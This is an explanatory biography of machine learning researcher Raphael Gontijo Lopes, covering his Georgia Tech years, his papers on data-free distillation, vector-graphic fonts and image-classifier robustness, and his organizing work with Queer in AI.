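# Raphael Gontijo Lopes: From Georgia Tech to Google Brain and OpenAI

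## Who is Raphael Gontijo Lopes, and how did he get from Georgia Tech to Google?

Raphael Gontijo Lopes is a machine learning researcher from Brazil. He studied computer science at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, then joined Google as a trainee researcher. He stayed on at Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group, and later moved to OpenAI. His best-known research is on robustness, which is how well an image classifier keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data. He also helped start Queer in AI, a volunteer organization for queer researchers in the field.

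He arrived at Georgia Tech in 2014, posted his first paper in October 2017 and appeared on the list of degree candidates in May 2018. By the end of that year he was working at Google. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists papers from 2017 to 2023, most of them from 2019 to 2022. His name is given as Raphael Gontijo Lopes there and on most of his papers, but the hyphenated Gontijo-Lopes and the short form Rapha also appear in print, and Georgia Tech once spelled it "Gontigo". Other researchers tend to cite him as "R. G. Lopes" or "Lopes", so a search under any single form misses some of his work.

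### Georgia Tech and The Agency

Most of what Georgia Tech has published about his student years concerns a club called The Agency, which Jesse Rosalia and a few friends founded in early 2013 to build a self-driving car. According to The Agency at Georgia Tech, they began by attaching a computer and motors to a child's ride-on car. They then worked with the university's robotics club to build a larger vehicle, Buzzmobile, which mostly drove itself in the 2014 homecoming parade. Later officers broadened the club's focus to AI and machine learning in general, with a weekly project session and a weekly lecture.

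Lopes knew nobody at the university when he came from Brazil. He called joining the club "his best decision in college" in Georgia Tech's *The Agency Celebrates Five Years of Autonomous Vehicles and More* (December 2018). He told the university that the friends he made there were friends for life, and he stayed with them when work brought him back to Atlanta from San Francisco. He joined in his sophomore (second) year, according to Georgia Tech's *Queer in AI Fosters Inclusion in the Research Community* (June 2019). The club lists him, without dates, among its past officers for external relations, and a photo caption in the anniversary article places him in the 2017 leadership team. Neither article describes what he did in the role.

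Georgia Tech's *Commencement* (2018), the programme for the ceremonies of 4 and 5 May, lists him among the candidates for a Bachelor of Science in Computer Science. Three asterisks by his name indicate "highest honor", which required a grade average of at least 3.55. The university printed the programme before it conferred the degrees, but its 2019 article describes him as an alumnus of the College of Computing, so he very likely graduated.

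### Distillation without the data

Understanding his first paper requires some familiarity with how neural networks learn. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, a researcher feeds it examples with known answers and computes the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. A program then uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to lower the loss, makes the adjustments, and repeats the process many thousands of times. People usually report a cruder measure called accuracy, which is the share of examples, normally ones held back from training, that the network labels correctly.

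Image researchers compare methods on shared collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Both matter for Lopes's later work on robustness. For the first paper, he used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

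*Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Lopes, Fenu and Starner, 2017) addresses the problem of compressing a neural network when its original training data is not fully available. Companies train large networks in data centres and then want small ones that fit on a phone. One method is knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed a version that divides the teacher's final scores by a number called the temperature. This softens the scores, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher rated as nearly right. The inputs given to the teacher ordinarily come from its original training set, but that set may be too big to share. A company may also have released only a small part of it, or be unable to release any because it contains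 biometric data.

Lopes and his two Georgia Tech colleagues proposed that whoever trains the teacher should also publish a summary of its activations, the values that the units inside the network take when the training data pass through. A second party can then work backwards. They start with an image of random noise, feed it to the teacher, compare the resulting activations with the stored ones, and adjust the pixels, leaving the weights alone, until the two agree as closely as possible. Formally, the procedure looks for

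x* = argmin l(φ(x), φ₀),

where φ(x) is the network's response to an image x, φ₀ is a target response taken from the stored record, and l is a loss that compares them. Many repetitions give a synthetic dataset on which to train the student.

Much of the paper compares options for what to store. The simplest record contains only the mean of each top-layer unit's value and the covariances, which describe how those units vary together. One can sample a plausible activation from these statistics and look for an image that reproduces it. However, many different images produce the same top-layer values, and most of them make poor training material. Keeping the same statistics for every layer narrows the search but still loses how units in successive layers work together. The researchers tried to recover some of this by switching off a fixed set of units for each batch of images. The reconstructed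 digits looked more like real ones, but the student's accuracy fell from 76.38% to 76.23%.

They did better with a method from signal processing. It treats the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as connections, and an activation pattern s as a signal on that graph. If A is the matrix of connections and A = VJV⁻¹ is its Jordan decomposition, the graph Fourier transform of the signal is ŝ = V⁻¹s. As in image compression, they kept only the largest coefficients, and a tenth of them was enough for a close reconstruction. Decomposing the matrix of a whole network takes a lot of computation, so they also tried the method on pairs of layers, which takes less computation but more storage.

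| How the network learned | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, real data | 96.95% | 98.91% | 80.82% |
| Student, real data | 95.70% | 98.65% | 81.59% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 95.74% | 98.91% | 69.53% |
| Student, top-layer statistics | 68.75% | 77.30% | 54.12% |
| Student, all-layer statistics | 76.38% | 85.61% | no result |
| Student, spectral record of all layers | 89.41% | 90.28% | 77.56% |
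| Student, spectral record of layer pairs | 91.24% | 92.47% | 76.94% |

There is no CelebA result for the all-layer statistics because the covariance matrices grow too fast in larger convolutional networks. On MNIST, the student networks had about half as many parameters as their teachers.

The digit results show that the idea works, but with a loss of accuracy. A student that reaches 92.47% makes more than five times as many errors as the same network trained on real digits, and MNIST is an easy test. The CelebA column is harder to interpret. The task was to detect one attribute that roughly half the faces have, so 54.12% is barely better than guessing. The spectral methods beat ordinary distillation by seven or eight percentage points, even though ordinary distillation used real faces. But ordinary distillation also scored 12 points below plain training of the same student, which suggests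 that the baseline was weak.

"Data-free" also overstates the method's independence from the training data. The original trainer must collect the activation records, and in the experiments even the starting noise used the average brightness and spread of the training images. The researchers also did not measure how much such a record might reveal about the people in a private dataset, which is an awkward omission because privacy was one of the reasons for doing without the data. A note on the manuscript says it was under review for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, but dblp lists only the preprint.

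Other researchers took the problem further. Gou's survey *Knowledge Distillation* (2020) covered the method and identified producing varied, high-quality synthetic data as the hard part. Researchers are still working on that part. *Close Shortcut Wins Long* (2026), which cites the 2017 paper, concerns the search for "diverse and stable" generators, the networks that produce the synthetic examples. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) deals with distillation between networks of different designs, and *Seeing the Whole Picture* (2025) with semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image.

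### Dialogue about videos

In June 2018, a month after the commencement ceremonies, Lopes was the third of eleven authors on a paper from Georgia Tech and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog (AVSD) Challenge at DSTC7* (Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues, 2018) introduced a public competition in which a system was given a short video with sound and the conversation about it so far, and had to produce the next reply. Two of the Georgia Tech authors, Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, had earlier worked on the same kind of dialogue about still images.

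To collect the data, the team paid pairs of online workers to chat about a video that only one of them had watched. The other saw only the first, middle and last frames, and so knew what the scene looked like but had to ask what happened in it. After ten rounds of questions and answers, the questioner wrote a summary of the video. The first release covered 7,043 videos for training and 1,465 for validation and testing. In the competition, human judges rated the best entry 22% higher than the organizers' baseline, according to *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (2019). The 2018 paper does not list individual contributions, so Lopes's share of the work is unknown.

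### The Google AI Residency

Google started its residency to train newcomers in machine learning research. The first class, in 2016, had 27 members, all in Google Brain. Google later added other research teams and renamed the programme from Brain Residency to AI Residency. It compared the twelve months to a year in a master's or doctoral programme. Residents began with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes and a project of about a week, then chose longer projects from a list or proposed their own. Their mentors changed with their projects. Applicants needed a degree in a technical subject or equivalent experience, but no doctorate, so the programme was a realistic route into research for someone with a new bachelor's degree.

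Applications for the 2018 class of the Google AI Residency opened in October 2017, the month Lopes posted the distillation paper, and the class began work in June 2018 (Google, 2018). His exact start date is not on record. According to a footnote in his April 2019 paper on vector graphics, the work was done during the residency, and Georgia Tech called him a Google AI Resident that June. In *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, Meckley (2019), who managed the programme, listed the vector graphics model and the founding of Queer in AI among the achievements of the cohort that finished in autumn 2019. Meckley did not name the residents responsible, but both achievements fit Lopes, and the dates fit the class of 2018.

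### Letters as drawing commands

In *A Learned Representation for Scalable Vector Graphics*, Lopes, Ha and colleagues (2019) trained a model to generate letters and digits as vector graphics. A vector graphic is a list of drawing instructions (go to this point, draw a line, draw a curve), so it stays sharp at any size, while a picture stored as a grid of pixels turns blocky when enlarged. Fonts use the vector format for this reason. His co-authors David Ha, Douglas Eck and Jonathon Shlens all worked at Google Brain.

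The team collected 14 million characters from roughly 220,000 fonts, covering digits and upper- and lower-case Latin letters. They described each character using four types of command: move, line, curve and stop. They left out characters that needed more than 50 commands and rewrote the rest so that each shape began at its topmost point and ran clockwise. Without that convention, the model would have had no way to determine where to start drawing.

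The model has two parts, which the team trained one after the other. The first is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a character, and the code, z, has 32 numbers. The network also receives a label that identifies the character, so z doesn't have to include that information and mostly describes style, such as weight, slant and serifs.

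The team then froze this part and trained a second network, an LSTM, to draw. An LSTM processes sequences and carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, it takes in z, the label and the previous command, and outputs probabilities for the next command and its coordinates. The program then samples from these probabilities.

Because the model separates style from identity, it can draw the other 61 characters of a font in a similar style from a single letter, by keeping that letter's z and changing the label. Averaging the codes of five letters made the results more consistent for most of the 19 fonts tested. The researchers could also subtract the average code of non-bold characters from that of bold ones and add the difference to any other font's code to make it heavier. But nearly all of this evidence is visual, and the characters shown were the best of ten samples.

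The failures come from how the model draws. One unlikely sample early in a "3" led to further errors that the model could not recover from, and small inaccuracies added up until the two ends of a "6" failed to meet. Training probably made this worse, because the drawing network always received the correct previous command and never had to continue from its own mistakes. The model also did badly on highly stylized characters and on the digit 7, partly because of incorrect labels, since some fonts store an unrelated symbol under the code for a digit.

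Lopes and colleagues suggested that networks built on attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, might do better. Zini, Frigieri and Baraldi (2026) have since built an autoencoder of that type in *A Scalable Vector Graphics Latent Space*. It encodes the drawn paths directly, whereas the 2019 model started from a picture of them, and it can handle the parts of any vector image. They report using over 150 times less computation than methods that process a drawing token by token, and they say the field had still lacked a general, invertible code for vector graphics.

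## What did he find out about robust image classifiers at Google Brain, and with whom?

While still a resident at Google, Lopes began to study why image classifiers fail on pictures slightly worse than the ones they learned from. A standard network that labels 96% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly gets only 54% right when the photographs contain impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Between 2019 and 2021, Lopes was first or second author of four papers on how training affects a classifier's mistakes. Ekin Cubuk of Google Brain co-authored all four. Cubuk was also the first author of AutoAugment, which automatically searches for useful ways to alter training images.

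Altering training images is known as data augmentation. Flipping or cropping each picture at random, for example, gives the network more variety to learn from. To measure robustness, the early papers used a benchmark of common corruptions by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. It damages test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The damaged versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The usual score is the mean corruption error:

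mCE = (1/K) Σₖ [ Σₛ Eₖ,ₛ(f) / Σₛ Eₖ,ₛ(f₀) ],

where K is the number of corruptions, Eₖ,ₛ(f) is the share of images that model f gets wrong under corruption k at severity s, and f₀ is a baseline model. A score of 0.8 means that, averaged over the kinds of damage, the error rate is a fifth lower than the baseline's.

### Patch Gaussian

In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) examined two common image augmentations. They found that Cutout, which fills a random square of the image with the dataset's average colour, raised accuracy on clean images but did not make the network more robust. Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to every pixel, made the network more robust but less accurate. Some researchers had argued that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness was unavoidable. Gontijo Lopes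 worked with Cubuk, Ben Poole and Justin Gilmer at Google Brain, and with Dong Yin, an intern from UC Berkeley.

Their solution was to add the noise only inside a square patch:

1. Rescale the pixel values so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Pick a random point in the image and centre a square of width W on it. Part of the square may fall outside the image.
3. Pick a noise level σ at random between 0 and a chosen maximum.
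4. To each value inside the square, add a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
5. Raise any value below 0 to 0, lower any value above 1 to 1, and leave the rest of the image alone.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and a patch width of 25 worked well. Suppose the square is centered on the image and σ is 0.5. The noise then covers 625 of the 1,024 pixels. Adding noise of −0.15 to a value of 0.4 gives 0.25, and adding +0.45 to a value of 0.7 gives 1.15, which step 5 lowers to 1. If the square were centered on the top left corner instead, it would cover only 169 pixels.

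Patch Gaussian matches or resembles the two older methods at its extremes. If W is large enough for the patch to cover the whole picture, it is Gaussian augmentation. If σ is very high, the noise destroys everything inside the patch, much as Cutout does, although the patch is speckled instead of flat.

| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
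| CIFAR-10, flips and crops only | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, Cutout (16-pixel patch) | 97.0% | 1.002 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet, flips and crops only | 76.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet, Cutout | 76.2% | 1.007 | 1.005 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | 75.6% | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 0.872 | 0.969 |

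The CIFAR-10 results, from Wide ResNet, support the paper's title. The ImageNet results in the table, from ResNet-50, support it less well, because clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The team had looked for the most robust settings that kept this network's clean accuracy at 76.0% or higher, so the small loss partly reflects the minimum they chose. Most of ResNet-50's gain was on noise, the corruption most like what the network saw in training. On the other corruptions the score improved by only 3%. The larger ResNet-200 did better, with clean accuracy rising from 78.6% to 78.7% and mCE, measured against the same ResNet-50 baseline, falling from 0.881 to 0.736.

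The method also helped with object detection, where a network has to find objects as well as name them. On COCO, a standard dataset, the usual precision score rose from 33.2 to 34.2 on clean images and from 11.6 to 26.1 on noisy ones. Adding noise to the whole image gave the same 26.1 on noisy images but lowered the clean score to 29.3.

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues reported the best results at the time on both corruption benchmarks. AugMix, a method that built on AutoAugment, soon beat their ImageNet-C result.

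### Which details a network relies on

In earlier work with Nic Ford, Gilmer and Cubuk had noticed that training with noise protected networks against some corruptions but made them more vulnerable to others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) offered an explanation in the same month as the Patch Gaussian paper. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The fifth member of the team was Jonathon Shlens, who had worked with Gontijo Lopes on vector graphics.

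The explanation depends on frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions, and a Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern the image contains. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, carry gradual changes such as the shading of a sky, while narrow stripes, or high frequencies, carry fine detail such as fur or grain. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high ones than a photograph does. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies. The researchers hypothesized that a network trained with noise learns to ignore fine detail and depend on broad patterns, so it does badly when something disturbs those patterns.

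The accuracy of three Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10-C largely fits this:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 71% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 91% | 81% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 86% |

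Motion blur is an exception, since blurring removes fine detail and noise training should have helped.

The team got more direct evidence by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate for each frequency. The result is a "heat map" of a network's weak spots. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. Adversarial training, which uses images altered on purpose to fool the network, had a similar effect. When the team put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies from its input, the network did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast, as the hypothesis predicts.

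Another experiment went against the idea that only frequency matters. The researchers trained on noise with the same frequency profile as fog. By that idea, this should have protected against fog, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggested that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content. The hypothesis therefore explains the effects of noise training well but is much less useful for designing new augmentations.

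AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off, even though its developers had tuned it only for accuracy on clean images. The researchers first removed its brightness and contrast operations, because these would have exposed the model to the benchmark's own corruptions during training. AutoAugment still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions and lowered the mCE to 0.64. The researchers took this as evidence that a varied mix of alterations works better than any single one, but noted that AutoAugment did worse than ordinary training at some frequencies.

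In the paper, the team also showed that an attacker with no knowledge of a network could push its accuracy on ImageNet below 10% by adding a single strong wave pattern to the pictures, although people could still recognize the objects. They argued against expecting defences that remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, to stop deliberate attacks, because an ordinary network has weaknesses at nearly every frequency.

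Heat maps also helped to explain Patch Gaussian. Networks trained with noise over the whole image discarded fine detail in their first layer, which probably lowered their accuracy. Networks trained with Patch Gaussian still used fine detail in that layer, but noise at high frequencies changed their final outputs less.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) later turned the diagnosis into a training method in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They calculated a network's sensitivity to each frequency from its gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. They added a term to the training loss to adjust this sensitivity, and the resulting networks did better on robustness tests.

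### Affinity and diversity

Neither AutoAugment nor Patch Gaussian explained what makes an augmentation good. One old idea was that altered images should look like real ones. But nobody photographs a dog with a grey square over its face, and Cutout still helps on CIFAR-10. Another idea was that variety matters most. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed a measure for each idea. Lopes and Sylvia Smullin contributed equally, and the fourth author was Ethan Dyer. The preprint defined affinity as a difference in accuracy and diversity as a training loss. Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, the version published at the ICLR conference, turned both into ratios:

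affinity = A(m, D′val) / A(m, Dval)

diversity = E[L on D′train] / E[L on Dtrain]

In the first formula, m is a network trained on unaltered images, A is its accuracy, Dval is a set of held-out images and D′val is the same set after augmentation. An affinity of 1 means that the augmentation doesn't change the network's accuracy. In the second, L is the final training loss, which is higher when the training images are harder to fit. The top line is for a network trained with the augmentation, and the bottom line is for one trained without it.

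If a network classifies 90% of ordinary validation images correctly and 72% of rotated ones, the affinity of rotation is 72/90 = 0.8. If the final training loss is 0.03 with rotation and 0.01 without it, the diversity is 3.

The team tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and more than 220 on ImageNet. Neither measure alone predicted accuracy. Rotating half the images by 45 degrees had an affinity below 0.83 but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points. When the researchers rotated images by 60 degrees and varied how often, accuracy peaked at intermediate values of both measures.

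Affinity and diversity predicted accuracy better together. When the team compared augmentations in pairs, the one with higher accuracy also had higher affinity, higher diversity, or both in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet. But this test is easier to pass than it looks. About three-quarters of pairs would pass by chance if the measures were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, and every pair would pass if high affinity always came with low diversity. *DivAug* (2021) found that the two measures conflict to some extent and suggested that there may be a "sweet spot" between them. The better evidence is that among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity consistently gave higher accuracy, and among those with similar affinity, higher diversity generally did too.

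Diversity also has the practical drawback that calculating it requires training a network with the augmentation, and at that point one could just measure the accuracy. The researchers acknowledged this and found that the loss after ten passes through the data was a good substitute that required less computation.

In one experiment, the team altered each training image once and reused the result, so that the network trained on no more distinct images than it would have without augmentation. Almost every augmentation then did worse than none, which suggests that augmentation helps by supplying new examples. In another, they switched augmentation off partway through training. Turning every image upside down throughout training cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third left the network slightly better than one trained without flipped images.

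The preprint's final section, on social effects, warned that augmentation could amplify biases in a small dataset. It also expressed hope that understanding augmentation better would spare people with little money the thousands of hours of computing that automatic searches used.

Other researchers adopted the terms affinity and diversity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) calls them two of the most critical measures for judging an augmentation and gives the 2021 formula for affinity. It also covers newer versions that compare original and altered images by their features, the numbers a network computes to describe them. According to several studies in the survey, augmentations work best when both measures are high.

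### Why a weaker model can help a stronger one

A larger limitation of augmentation was that neither it nor any other robustness method gave consistent gains when Taori and colleagues tested them on natural changes, such as new photographs or sketches of the same objects. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that the first model to give consistent gains was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. Google had a similar model called ALIGN. Both could classify images "zero-shot", without further training on the task, by comparing a picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon".

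These models also let researchers revisit an earlier finding that accurate classifiers rarely miss an image that less accurate ones get right, as if they all learned the same things and some learned more. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) suspected that this was only because researchers had trained them all in similar ways. Yann Dauphin, like the other two, worked at Google Brain.

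They compared a ResNet-50 with models that differed from it by increasing degrees, first in random starting weights, then in training settings, architecture, training objective and finally dataset. The study used 82 models, but the main comparison included only those with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one model got right, which they called error inconsistency. It rose as the training methods became more different.

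They then combined the two models' predictions into an ensemble, in which the more confident model usually decides. Let b be the share of images that both models get right, d the share that only one gets right, and c the fraction of that second group that the ensemble gets right. The models' average accuracy is b + d/2, and the ensemble's is roughly b + cd, so the gain is about d(c − ½). If c is above ½, the gain is larger when the models make different mistakes more often.

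Suppose two models each classify 76 of 100 pictures correctly. If they were trained alike, they might both be right on 70, leaving 12 that only one model gets right. An ensemble of the two that gets 7 of those 12 right scores 77. If they were trained differently, they might both be right on only 64, leaving 24 that only one gets right, and an ensemble that gets 20 of those right scores 84. In the study, as training methods diverged, there were more pictures that only one model got right, and the ensemble classified a larger share of them correctly. Combining ResNet-50, which had 76.5% accuracy, with zero-shot ALIGN, which had 75.5%, gave 83.4%.

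The value of c rose because the models had different specialities and were more confident within them. A small version of CLIP did better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. A weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one if it is confidently right where the stronger one is wrong. Combining zero-shot CLIP (63.3% accuracy) with a ResNet-50 (76.2%) gave 77.7%. A model with 82.9% accuracy reached 86.7% after the researchers added only models that scored 77.4% or less.

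The researchers found a similar pattern in the models' internal features. To reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet, they needed 2,304 features from a pair of networks that differed only in their starting weights, but just 512 from a pair trained on different datasets. The second pair's features overlapped less, so each one added more.

"Weaker" here means only a lower ImageNet score. Some of the helpful models were trained on much larger datasets, so they added information that was not in ResNet-50's training data. Only two models in the study changed the training objective but kept the same dataset, so it is hard to say how much the objective and the dataset each contributed. The acknowledgements include Alec Radford and Sam Altman of OpenAI, among many others.

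An ensemble takes a lot of computation because it has to run every model it contains. Two papers led by Mitchell Wortsman of the University of Washington, with Lopes as a middle author, sought similar benefits from a single network. In the first, fine-tuning CLIP, meaning training it further on ImageNet, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average on five natural variations from 73.4% to 68.6%. Wortsman and colleagues then averaged each weight in the original network with the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned one, and the resulting network scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the variations. As in the ensemble study, the two original models made different mistakes, and each tended to be more confident on the kind of data it handled better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, extended the averaging to many fine-tuned copies of one model,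 and credited the work by Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk as the inspiration for varying the training settings between copies. They fine-tuned a large Google model 58 times, averaged 14 of the copies and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, then a record. The gain was small, since the best single copy, chosen on held-out data, scored 90.72%, but the averaged model took no more computation to run than a single copy. The method needs copies that share a starting point, because averaging networks trained separately from scratch usually gives one that does no better than chance. Unlike a true ensemble, averaging the weights also didn't make the model's confidence more accurate.

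## What did he organize, and what has he said in public about AI and power?

While he worked at Google, Lopes spent several years organizing events for researchers who felt out of place in AI. He attended NeurIPS in 2017 and realized that the field had no group for queer people. Georgia Tech reported in its June 2019 article that, as a gay Latino man, he did not feel welcome at conferences. He found it hard to meet other queer people there, and harder still to hear a careful discussion of how a dataset records gender. So he helped start Queer in AI.

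The group began with social events, held in the conference building where possible so that allies and people who were not out could come. Lopes said that many researchers lack the community that queer people in cities have, and that seeing the group at a conference could reassure them. The group's workshops covered practical matters, such as gender-neutral bathrooms and pronoun stickers, and research questions, such as how language software handles gender and how datasets leave out people who are neither men nor women. By late June 2019, the group had held socials at four major conferences and workshops at two, with 50 to 90 people at each event.

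Lopes hoped that the group would appear at every major AI conference, offer conference scholarships and keep people in touch all year through a mailing list. He said "there are some implicit assumptions about the things we do in AI" and thought it important to challenge them. He wanted to keep machine learning from becoming "another force of oppression in society", but said the group was positive about its future. He praised people working on fairness, justice and "radical AI". He did not discuss regulation, catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

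### Who founded it, and when

Sources differ on who founded the group, but "co-founder" best fits the evidence for Lopes. Georgia Tech calls him a co-founder. Queer in AI's website also lists him as "a co-founder", and lists the data scientist Natalia Bilenko as "a founding organizer". But short biographies from 2020 call Lopes "the founder" and describe William Agnew, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, the same way. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), a long paper by the group's organizers about its work, names no founder. Lopes is one of its 49 named authors.

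Ovalle and colleagues describe an informal meetup at NeurIPS 2017 and a founding in 2018. That probably explains why USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, gives 2017 as the launch year, while Georgia Tech counts the December 2018 events in Montreal as the first.

Lopes helped run the group's workshops at NeurIPS in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and at ICML, another large machine learning conference, in 2019. Agnew chaired the first. The listed organizers of the 2020 workshop, held online on 8 December, were Lopes, Luke Stark, Melvin Selim Atay and ST John. In *Queer in AI Workshop @ NeurIPS 2020*, Gontijo Lopes, Stark and colleagues (2020) wrote that the pandemic, protests against police brutality and climate breakdown ruled out business as usual. They asked participants to bring "a radical spirit" to their technical and social work, and warned that classification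 systems could out and target queer people. The programme had panels on teaching AI ethics, academic publishing and what to do about computer vision, Lopes's field. Stark opened and closed the day, and Lopes had no listed talk.

### How Queer in AI works

Queer in AI had a president and officers for its first two years. The organizers then dropped these roles because they thought no small group could represent such a varied community, and because prominent queer activists often face harassment. They moved most of the planning to Slack, where 45 of the 49 active channels were open to every member and the other four were for matters involving personal information. Anyone could read the discussions and volunteer, and no one needed experience to run a workshop.

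The group had over 500 members in late 2021, according to *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), a paper on AI risk management by Agnew and three other organizers. By early 2023 it had about 870, in more than 47 countries. Its activity and budget grew as well:

| Year | Workshops | Social events | Spending | Sponsorship from Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | 1 | none listed | none listed |
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | $15,079 | $7,500 |
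| 2019 | 2 | 5 | $28,036 | $20,000 |
| 2020 | 2 | 11 | $33,532 | $20,000 |
| 2021 | 3 | 10 | $107,372 | none |
| 2022 | 5 | 7 | $100,658 | none |

Much of the increase in spending went to helping people apply to graduate school, which Lopes had not mentioned in 2019. He had spoken then of scholarships for conferences. In 2022 the group spent $6,941 on conference travel, lodging and registration, and about six times as much on graduate school applications. Fees, compulsory tests and transcripts can cost an applicant more than $1,000 in one round. The group offered up to $750 per person in the first year and up to $1,250 after that, asked for little paperwork and did not try to judge who deserved the money. Between 2020 and early 2023, it gave about $128,000 to 160 people.

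Forty-six recipients, fewer than a third of the total, answered a feedback survey. Of these, 40% said the money had saved them from skipping groceries or bills, and most said it had let them apply to more programmes, about six on average. The organizers did not report how many recipients got a place. They acknowledged that the money ends up with wealthy universities and the companies that run the tests.

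When the pandemic moved conferences online, some registration systems required legal names, and some chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian". The organizers wrote a guide to avoiding such problems. Few conferences adopted it, but the organizers helped NeurIPS, ICML and others revise their forms. They sometimes had to threaten to withdraw their events before anything changed.

Many transgender researchers have published under a name they no longer use, and every citation that repeats it can out them. With a separate working group, Queer in AI campaigned for policies that let authors correct their names, and most AI venues now have such a policy. Queer in AI members also wrote a program that checks the author list of each reference in a paper against public databases and flags any mismatch. The Association for Computational Linguistics built the program into its system for checking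 final versions of papers.

### What the organizers say went wrong

Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge the group's weaknesses. A hierarchy remained after the officers were removed. Experienced "core organizers" had more say than others, and newcomers could find it hard to work out how to join in. The group paid administrators, whose terms were limited to one year. All activities required English, meetings suited American and European time zones, and most events took place at conferences that few researchers from poorer countries could afford. Volunteers needed spare time and another source of income. In a survey of organizers, 70% said they did not have enough time, and some former organizers described exhaustion and anxiety.

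The group had the most trouble keeping to its principles over money. In 2022, it received $78,000 from corporate sponsors, $13,711 from donations and $5,000 from grants. In return, these companies could recruit at events, give short talks and see the résumés of members who agreed to share them. Payments were also highly centralized. The group's parent charity, oSTEM, allowed only one organizer to send money through PayPal, which works badly in India, China and much of Africa.

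In 2021–22, 252 people answered Queer in AI's community survey. 74% said that a lack of role models had been an obstacle to their career in AI, and 77% said the same about a lack of community. Respondents rated how welcome they felt at AI conferences at 3.38 out of 5, and at the group's own workshops at 4.16. The organizers sent the survey to their members and to people who came to their events, and posted it on their website, so it is good evidence of what those people wanted, but much weaker evidence about queer researchers who had never heard of the group or had decided not to join.

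The paper won a Best Paper award at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Queer in AI wins best paper*.

### The argument about fairness

In the same paper, the organizers criticize the usual technical approach to fairness, giving more detail on the kind of "implicit assumptions" Lopes had mentioned in 2019. Researchers often define fairness as a mathematical condition, such as requiring a loan-approval system to approve the same share of applicants from each group. To check this, someone has to know each applicant's group.

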